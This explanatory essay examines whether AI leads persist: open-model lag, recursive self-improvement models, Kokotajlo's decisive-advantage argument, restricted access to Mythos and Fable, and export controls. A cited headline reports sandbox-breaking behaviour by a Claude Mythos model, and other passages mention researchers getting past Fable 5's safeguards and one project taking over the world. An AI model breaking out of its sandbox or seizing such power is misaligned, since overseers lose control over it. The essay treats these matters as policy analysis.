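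Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open models, because developers may train their models for these tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions are not freely available. On both kinds, the lag was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. The private figure could be too high, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers, whose setups may have subtle faults.

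In cyber skills, by contrast, open-weight models have been catching up with the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In July 2026, it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put the lag at 4 to 7 months (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not the best of its time.

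AISI tested only cyber skills and warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April 2026, these two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded. Any lag measured this way covers only levels that open models have already reached, so a recent jump by the leaders is left out of the measurement until a follower matches it.

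How close Moonshot's Kimi K3 came to the leading US models depended on the test. In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But when AISI and its American counterpart tested K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it was far behind the leading US models, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

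Later measurements of the lag are close to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research, reports about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026) and 6–7 months for cyber skills (October). Using the ECI, Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

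The lag may also rise and fall in cycles. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic models, which carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, a frontier developer jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. This would explain why the lag was smallest when R1 appeared, and it means a few months of data can't establish a trend.

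These figures show that followers have stayed within about a year of the leaders for several years. They don't show that spillovers alone kept them there, because the followers' own compute grew too. Ho tentatively attributes the steady capability gap to a gap in total compute that has not changed much. A follower whose budget had not grown could have fallen further behind. And if progress speeds up, the ratio of the leaders' capability to the followers' can grow even while the lag in months stays the same.

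### Changes of leader

The lead at the frontier changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the longest lead since then, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026 and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. These figures count changes between models, including models from the same company. Globaia, a website that uses the same index, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4.

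The economist Brad DeLong points out in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that OpenAI had the best model and by far the most users in the summer of 2023, but other companies later overtook it. If learning by doing were strong, OpenAI's programmers should have learned more from all that use than their rivals could, and pulled further ahead. The fact that they didn't is good evidence against a very strong effect, at least at the time. But it is only one case, and the rivals had the money to keep training larger models.

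One company can stay ahead in research even when the top-ranked model keeps changing. Suppose that company A's research is always four weeks ahead of company B's. Each releases a model every 14 weeks, and B's releases fall halfway between A's. When B releases a model, A's latest is seven weeks old. A's research lead makes up for only four of those weeks, so B's new model is better by three weeks of progress. A retakes the top spot with its next release seven weeks later, and the two continue to alternate. On this schedule, A would need a research lead of more than seven weeks to stay at the top of the ranking.

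Frequent changes in the lead are also weak evidence that an equal start would last without further help. The companies that trade the lead have kept raising their spending, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole. Their rivalry shows that several companies can stay close while investors and customers keep paying for larger training runs, but not what would happen to a developer that received an equal share of compute once and then had to fund itself from sales. The lead can also keep changing hands among the remaining companies after others can no longer afford to compete.

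Nobody has observed these companies starting out equal either. They entered at different times with different amounts of money, compute and staff, so we can't tell from their records whether a small initial gap grew or shrank. A ranking of models might look the same whether the companies had started out equal or a late entrant had spent heavily to catch up.

Rankings also omit models that companies use only internally. Edwards and Emberson note that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so open models would be further behind than measured. Similarly, a leading company could drop to third place in the public rankings while its own researchers used a better model than any listed.

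## Whether AI that does AI research makes a lead last

A company that keeps its best model in-house can still use it to build the next one. If this makes its research faster than its rivals', its lead could grow even over developers with equal compute. For that to happen, better models have to speed up AI research, the leader has to use them before anyone else, and the speed-up has to add more to the lead than leaks and imitation take away.

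The leader's head start is the easiest of these to believe, because employees can use a model before customers can. Willison (2026) reproduced a chart of what OpenAI's researchers spend on AI. Median daily spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the head start would have been about five weeks, since customers began getting the model in early September.

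### When progress speeds itself up

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what happens if AI can do all the work of AI researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. In its toy model, the chips at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

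If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if they get harder faster than the number of researchers grows.

Eth and Davidson express this with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. Progress therefore accelerates without extra compute only if r is above 1.

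Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Progress is fast at first even when r is 0.7, with software improving about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Their estimates range from about 1 to 4, before adjusting for the limits of fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find that such estimates are uncertain enough that r could be above or below 1. One reason is that nobody has a good measure of research input. For example, counts of papers in one field miss ideas that came from other fields.

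Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that software improvements alone would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, with about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy objected that half the inputs to one of its key estimates were guesses by five lab employees. The top of Sytsma's range for self-reinforcing technology also depends on estimates of this kind.

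### What acceleration does to a fixed delay

Suppose a follower does everything the leader does, exactly four months later. The ratio between them is then the factor by which the leader has improved in the last four months. It stays constant if growth is exponential, rises if the growth rate increases, and shrinks if the growth rate falls. The table shows this ratio for the two examples with papers and for a case where every doubling takes two months. The calculations assume that progress is smooth between doublings and that the follower starts in month 4.

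| Months since the leader started | Ratio if doublings take 2, 3, 4.5… months | Ratio if every doubling takes 2 months | Ratio if doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.1… months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 4 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 4 | 14 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 4 | 48 |

Acceleration also magnifies tiny delays. If the follower in the last column started only one day after the leader, it would be 1% behind at first and 8% behind in month 7. Parity is unstable here even though both developers have the same chips and methods and neither hinders the other.

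But the same reasoning implies that the lead is temporary. In the last column, software would become infinitely good after eight months, which is impossible, so growth has to slow at some point. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to cause this, though they don't know how far above the first fully automated systems those limits lie. Once growth slows, the ratio shrinks, and a follower on the same path reaches the leader's final level four months after the leader does. The lead lasts only if the leader uses those months to gain something the follower can't copy later, such as most of the world's chip supply.

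### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one AI project could become powerful enough to take over the world even if AI progress were gradual. Kokotajlo starts from the view, which he attributes to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that a 30-year lead in the industrial era would have been enough for world conquest. For example, he thinks the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the whole world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, an equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years.

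Kokotajlo argues that a project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, contrary to a common objection. In his model, each project publishes some of its innovations and keeps the rest secret. Suppose the leader makes 10 innovations a year, five rivals make 9 each, and all of them publish half. After two years there are 55 public innovations. The leader can use those and its own 10 secret ones, a total of 65, while each rival can use 64. The leader is ahead although it made less than a fifth of all the innovations, and its lead grows by half an innovation every year.

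In this example, though, the leader's advantage stays below 2% however long the race continues, because the shared stock grows too. A large lead requires either much more secrecy or past innovations that speed up new ones. Kokotajlo leaves this feedback out of the basic model and says adding it would make the gap grow much faster.

He also argues that leaks won't speed up as research does, because the people and institutions that keep secrets will be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He adds that the leader won't have to sell its best technology, which would expose it to copying, because investors or a parent company could support it for about five years. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive lead at 30% or more.

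One reply is that the other projects could form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be a single project with a decisive lead. He may be right about world power, but such a coalition could still keep its members equal to one another.

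His numbers also need correcting. In his main scenario, leaks cut a one-year lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, and most of that range is below the 30 years he considers sufficient.

The argument's weakest assumption is that a lead stays the same length in months while research speeds up. If everyone speeds up on the same day, the lead gets shorter. At ten times the speed, a follower one year behind would need only 1.2 months to cover the same ground, and the ratio between the two would not have changed. So the argument works only if each developer speeds up when its own models reach the necessary level, rather than when the leader's do. Kokotajlo later wrote that a key part of his argument contained a serious mistake.

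### What companies have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's researchers went from writing all their own code to using chatbots for short snippets, and then agents that write whole files. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites two of Anthropic's measurements. Lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from half the time for Claude models from 2025.

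In September 2026, Anthropic said in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, based on ratings by its own models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, the company said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

These findings are compatible because faster coding does not necessarily mean faster research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's new constraint is human review of all the code Claude produces. If writing code took 40% of a project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would still take 60% as long as before, making it only about 1.7 times as fast.

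Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in compute or human staff. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the result exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year
- the gain in research effort for each point that a model adds on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
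- the number of ECI points that a model gains when the natural logarithm of its effective compute rises by one, which is about 6.5

For the feedback to sustain itself, each point therefore has to raise productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model available in February 2025, when AI may not have helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

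The 9% is probably too high, because they consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate and human labour is only one input to research. But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. They list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pre-training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all stages of development. If the tenfold estimate were right and research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

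Fast progress doesn't show that AI research done by AI will make a lead last, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. In the paper's simplest model, more productive researchers speed up a developer's progress but don't change the reproduction number. A leader could therefore be advancing quickly because it has better staff or more chips, without any feedback from its own models.

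One experiment suggests that AI models doing research run out of ideas sooner than people do. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that human work on the speedrun costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000 each, and they made only small improvements. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some gains cheaply but levelled off after a few thousand dollars. If that is typical, a leader can't extend its lead very far just by running more copies of its model.

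### Whether the speed-up outruns the leaks

The 15% threshold concerns how fast the frontier advances, so it does not settle whether one developer's lead over another grows. A rough calculation can combine it with the effect of leaks. Suppose two developers have equal compute and each uses only its own models for research. At the rates above, algorithmic progress adds about 7 points a year to the ECI (6.5 × ln 3), or 0.6 a month. Suppose also that leaks close 10.6% of the gap each month, the illustrative rate that Gan chose for rival countries. The lead grows if the leader's extra research productivity adds more points each month than leaks remove.

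| Leader's advantage (ECI points) | Points lost to leaks each month | Productivity gain per point needed for the lead to grow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.85 | 12% |
| 16 | 1.70 | 9% |

The productivity gain per point needed to sustain a lead falls as the lead grows, because the gains compound. If each point is worth 9%, a lead must reach about 16 points to sustain itself, and smaller leads shrink. That is more than a year's progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Two developers who started equal would therefore tend to stay close, but one that fell more than a year behind might never catch up.

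All of this depends heavily on how quickly leaks close the gap. If leaks closed only 5.3% of it each month, a one-point lead would grow at a gain of about 9%, and equal starts would already be on the edge of instability. Secrecy could therefore matter as much as the quality of AI researchers.

### The dispute over compute

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. A developer that could suddenly run a hundred times as many AI researchers would have no more chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments already took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Running AI researchers uses chips too, which leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

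How much this slows research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If every idea needs a test of fixed size, a hundred times as many researchers achieve nothing extra once all the chips are in use. If research effort grows with the square root of the product of researchers and experiments, they achieve ten times as much. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute to estimate which case is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

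Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many tests of the same kind. Training runs can take months, which might limit how quickly one generation of AI follows another, but they argue that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Allowing for fixed hardware, however, lowers their estimates of r to between about 0.5 and 2, so by their own figures progress might slow down instead of accelerating.

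Smaller experiments solve the problem only if they show whether a method will work for a frontier model. If researchers have to test the method at close to frontier scale, their experiments must grow along with their models. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises in this way.

If the bottleneck is severe, developers with equal compute could not use better AI researchers to pull far ahead of each other. If it is mild, equal chips give much less protection, because a developer with an early lead in software could extend it without buying more hardware.

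### If followers can buy the same model

A developer that is behind could also rent the leader's model and use it for its own research. Both developers then have equally good AI researchers, except between the leader's first use of the model and its release. At today's speeds that delay matters little. A five-week head start puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.2 if capability doubles every four months, but would put it ahead by a factor of about 5.7 if capability doubled every two weeks.

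Renting the model doesn't give a follower the chips to run experiments and train a successor, or as many AI researchers as the leader has. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, though early AI researchers might need far more compute per task than ordinary use does. A follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute could run only a tenth as many copies.

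Some new methods may also be useless without enough training compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the follower has 10, and A is 10 for both. Their capabilities are 1,000 and 100. AI researchers then raise A to 100, and both developers receive the new algorithms immediately. The leader's capability rises to 10,000 but the follower's stays at 100, because it lacks the compute to exploit them. Complete sharing of ideas has widened the ratio from 10 to 100.

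Real algorithms are probably less one-sided. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that these algorithms favour large training runs partly because developers have kept making their runs larger. A follower with good AI researchers but few chips could have those researchers look for methods that work well in small runs, as some academic groups already do.

Renting also costs money, most of which goes to a competitor. If a follower's researchers each used $600 of AI a day, as OpenAI's median researcher did in August, the follower would pay about $150,000 per researcher over 250 working days. That is within the range Ho estimates for early-career salaries at DeepSeek. The leader pays only what it costs to run its own model, and the follower's fees help the leader buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that AI companies already have a reinvestment loop of this kind, although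 investors still fund most of those companies' spending.

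## Whether owners of the best models keep offering them to everyone

A follower can rent the leader's model only while the leader is willing and allowed to offer it. A lead in compute usually takes years to build, but a gap in model access can open in one evening, without any feedback. The leader may offer its best model only to chosen partners, ration it through prices and usage limits, or forbid customers from using it to build competing models. A government can also order the leader to cut customers off.

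### Chosen partners first

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It first gave the model to what Fortune (2026) calls an exclusive group of users. The reason for delaying wider release of such a model is that attackers could use it to find the same flaws. Suppose software makers need 60 days to fix what the model finds. Attackers would have up to 60 days to exploit the flaws if everyone got the model on the same day, but only up to 15 days if defenders got it 45 days early.

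OpenAI made a similar choice in September. It planned to release GPT-6 Astra but limit the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) classed Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

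On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that it went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for authorised security work, and that all approved customers in the programme would get it within weeks. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) puts the cost of the search at $1.2 million, which is about $1,300 per flaw. Few of these results have independent confirmation, but if they are roughly right, many criminal groups could afford to do the same with an unrestricted copy.

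Anthropic now sells one model as two products. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When Fable's filters block a cyber or biology request, an older model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1.

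This restriction hinders a company that builds AI models very little so far, because Fable's filters target hacking and biology, not AI research. The main problem is false alarms during ordinary programming. But an owner that wanted to keep its model's research skills to itself could use the same kind of filter to block help with training AI models.

Delaying outsiders' access matters more when new models arrive quickly. If a new version comes out every G months and outsiders get each one D months late, they have the newest version for a fraction 1 − D/G of the time. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, then Mythos 5.1, then Mythos 5.2 in November, so a new version arrived about every two and a half months. At that pace, outsiders would have the newest version only a fifth of the time if they waited two months for each release, and never if they waited two and a half.

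The delay grows only if the owner or its partners use the head start to advance faster, and it has recently shrunk. The public waited about two months between the first Mythos and Fable 5, but Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, and did the same with both 5.2 models.

### The June 2026 order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a US government order to stop every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees too, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers but kept selling its older models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had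 sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The legal basis was export control. In a letter seen by Bloomberg News, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export of the models (Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). The requirement included "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular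 frontier model.

It is legally unsettled whether export controls cover access to a model through the cloud. Andrew Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export controls regulate goods, software and technical information that cross a border. A model's weights can stay on a computer in the United States while people abroad use it through the cloud, so it isn't obvious what has been exported.

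Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

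On June 26, the Commerce Department let "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Fortune counted more than 100 US companies and federal agencies among them, and Reddie notes that the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to selected partners, as it had been from the start, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other partners, in the US and abroad, would regain access.

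By November, Anthropic was again choosing customers mainly through its own programmes. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. On November 30, Anthropic also opened the model to verified US public-sector security teams through an Amazon cloud service for government, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

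Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and developers that used it for research could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, so the episode probably had little effect on competition between developers. But it shows how unequal access could become under a longer order. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American developers would have kept the model while foreign ones lost it. The order, as Anthropic described it, also did not stop the company's American staff from using the model in their own research.

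*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was affected too, having received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A customer who loses one company's model can switch to another's, but that helps much less if the government restricts both.

### Terms that bar competitors

Even when everyone can buy access to a model at the same price, contract terms can rule out the use that matters most to another AI developer, while leaving a bank free to use the model in its main business. OpenAI's terms have for years forbidden customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms have forbidden customers to use its service to build a competing product.

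How much such a ban hurts followers depends on how broadly the owner reads it. It could cover only distillation, or it could also cover asking the model to write training code or plan an experiment. If owners enforced the broader reading, a follower could not legally rent the leader's model to do its own AI research.

Owners sometimes enforce these terms. In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking them, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons. A small developer that lost access might not have strong models of its own to fall back on, as OpenAI did.

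Anton Leicht's AI policy essay *Cut Off*, from the weeks before the June order, gives the commercial reason for such bans. A developer has to earn back what it spent on a model before someone distils it. If a model cost $1 billion and rivals need 18 months to copy it, the developer has to earn about $56 million a month above running costs, or about $167 million a month if they need only six months. Leicht therefore expects developers to check customers' identities more strictly and to make access depend partly on geopolitics. Such checks would also keep out some customers who never meant to copy anything.

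### Why owners ration access

An AI company has to run its model on chips for every request, and chips that serve one customer cannot serve another at the same time. Leicht calls access to a frontier model zero-sum for this reason. By contrast, another copy of a word processor costs its maker almost nothing, so the maker gains by selling to everyone who will pay.

Suppose a company uses 600 of its 1,000 chips to serve customers and the other 400 for research. If a new customer needs 50, the company must slow its research, give existing customers less or turn the new one away until it can get more chips. Leicht observed that Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was looking for space in other companies' data centres, including its rival xAI's.

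Companies often limit how much customers can use a model instead of refusing them access. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers to several of Anthropic's plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week. After that, they had to buy extra credits to use it. They could all still use the best model, but how much they could use it depended on what they could pay.

A company that owns one of the best models can use its chips to serve customers or to do its own research. Suppose an hour on a chip earns $4 from customers and is worth $3 to the company for research. The company will sell the hour. If better AI researchers raise the research value to $6, it will keep the hour unless customers offer more than $6. Customers may well offer more, since a better model is worth more to them too. But if AI speeds up AI research more than it helps other businesses, the company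 will sell less of its capacity or charge more for it, even if it doesn't want to exclude anyone.

### The token divide

Leicht predicts that frontier access will become selective because of scarce chips, security concerns and government involvement. He expects a new model to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to firms that pass strict checks. Ordinary users, small companies and many foreign governments would get it months later, mostly through finished products such as chatbots. They would have unrestricted access only once the next generation of models had started going through the same stages.

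Parts of Leicht's forecast have happened. The government intervened, and Claude Enterprise customers outside Anthropic's verification programme can now use Mythos 5.2 only through Claude Security, a finished product that scans their code for flaws. But the forecast fits cyber capabilities much better than general ones, because the public got Fable 5.2 on the day it came out. The evidence covers only about eight months, so we can't yet tell from it whether general access will narrow later.

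AI companies charge by the token, so a customer with more money can have a model read more documents, try more solutions or work for longer. In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that falling prices alone will not close this divide in access to AI.

An article in Tech Policy Press describes a hypothetical taqueria owner in Laredo, Texas, named Maria. Her landlord's lawyer, her insurer and her largest competitor all use AI against her interests, while she has a free chatbot that times out. The article proposes that the US government pay for a minimum amount of AI use for every American. Maria's problem is that her opponents can use more AI than she can, so doubling everyone's allowance would help her little.

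An opinion piece in Asia Times (2026) contrasts AI with email and broadband, which began as workplace privileges and then reached almost everyone. It argues that AI companies are instead moving from generous free use towards rationing. The comparison is only partly fair, because free chatbots today are far better than the best paid ones of a few years ago. Free users have gained a lot, even if the gap between them and the heaviest users has grown.

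Some of that gap would remain even if everyone had the same allowance and the same right to buy the best model, because some people don't know what to do with it. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) contrasts power users, who use AI to build software and even companies, with people who use it as a better search bar.

### What competition and falling prices can do

The main reply to Leicht and Wheeler is that AI companies want customers. Several sell models close to the frontier, and the lead changes often, so a company that refuses paying customers or charges them too much gives its rivals a chance to win their business.

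Competition keeps access open best when a company restricts its model to raise profits, and less well when every leading company has the same reason to restrict. After Anthropic limited access to Mythos, some customers hoped that OpenAI would release its own cyber model more widely, but Leicht points out that OpenAI limited it too. Neither company gains much by selling dangerous capabilities to people it can't vet, especially if the government might respond by restricting its other models.

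The price of a fixed level of capability falls quickly, as the 280-fold drop in the cost of GPT-3.5's performance showed. Leicht accepts this but argues that the best models keep getting more expensive. List prices don't support that. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 at its launch in March 2023. Fable 5.2, which is far more capable, costs $8 and $40, according to NDTV Profit.

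But a customer can now use many more tokens on a single job. A short question to GPT-4, with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out, cost about six cents. A long programming job for Fable 5.2, with 5 million tokens in and 200,000 out, would cost $48 at list price, or 800 times as much. The two jobs are not comparable, and $48 is cheap for work that might take a programmer several days. But a company that can afford a thousand such jobs a day has an advantage over one that can afford ten, and lower prices let both buy more.

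Maria may need only a model that can read an eviction notice and explain her rights, and such a model will soon cost almost nothing. Security teams are in a harder position, because attackers look for whatever the defenders missed. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 known software flaws. Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 of them, while Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, missed about 340. Both models may have done better than they would on unknown flaws, since these were already public and could have been in their training data. Still, a defender with the second-best model would have missed about 150 more flaws than an attacker with the best one.

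AI developers are closer to the security teams than to Maria, since customers and investors compare them with the best available model.

### Published weights

A developer that has downloaded a model's weights depends less on the owner's later decisions. The owner can change the licence for its next model or stop publishing weights, but it can't switch off copies that others already have. A government can forbid further distribution or threaten users with penalties, though it would have trouble finding every copy. The developer still needs chips to run the model and has no right to the next one.

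Open weights also protect people who normally use closed models. A customer who loses access to a closed model can switch to the best open one, which has been roughly four to ten months behind in recent measurements. If capability doubles every four months and the lag is six months, switching reduces the capability available to the customer by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(6/4)). That is a large loss, but the customer still has a model to use. This protection lasts only while someone keeps publishing weights near the frontier.

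The security case against publishing a model's weights is strong, because a mistake about how dangerous the model is can't be corrected afterward. When Anthropic learned of the method for getting around Fable 5's safeguards, it trained a new filter that it says blocks the method more than 99% of the time. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. But if a model's weights are published, users can remove its safeguards and run it where no one can monitor them.

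Supporters of open access reply that attackers already have capable open models. The Vanguard USA reports that security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits on the programme for defenders leave them worse off than attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed. Restricting the best closed model still gives the selected defenders a head start, but it would last only months if open models keep catching up at their recent pace. A bank with a large security team can fix its systems in that time, while a small hospital outside the programme gets no direct benefit until its software suppliers send out fixes. OpenAI's $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources could reduce this problem.

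The case for openness is weaker when a model can do something dangerous that no open model can. Publishing its weights would give attackers an ability they could not get from the weaker models they already have. Restriction also does harm, as Leicht acknowledges. He wants wide access because start-ups and other businesses discover uses for AI that its developers would not.

Leicht proposes making access harder to withdraw. A US ally would offer cheap energy to American companies that build data centres on its territory, in return for a contract that guarantees the ally access to frontier models. If a company broke the contract, the ally could cut off the power and leave it with an expensive, idle building. If the US government ordered companies to end the ally's access, it would face angry American companies with money at stake. This might work for a country with plenty of electricity, but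 a small AI developer has nothing comparable to withhold.

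## Whether an allocation made once can last

If a government gave a small developer chips outright, no AI company could switch them off later, but the chips would go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, a recent Nvidia GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. A developer given 200 P100s that year would now have the equivalent of about one GB300.

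### How quickly a fixed grant shrinks

Suppose a developer receives enough chips to match the largest current training run. If frontier training compute then grows fivefold each year, those chips will supply 1/5 of what a frontier run needs after one year and 1/125 after three.

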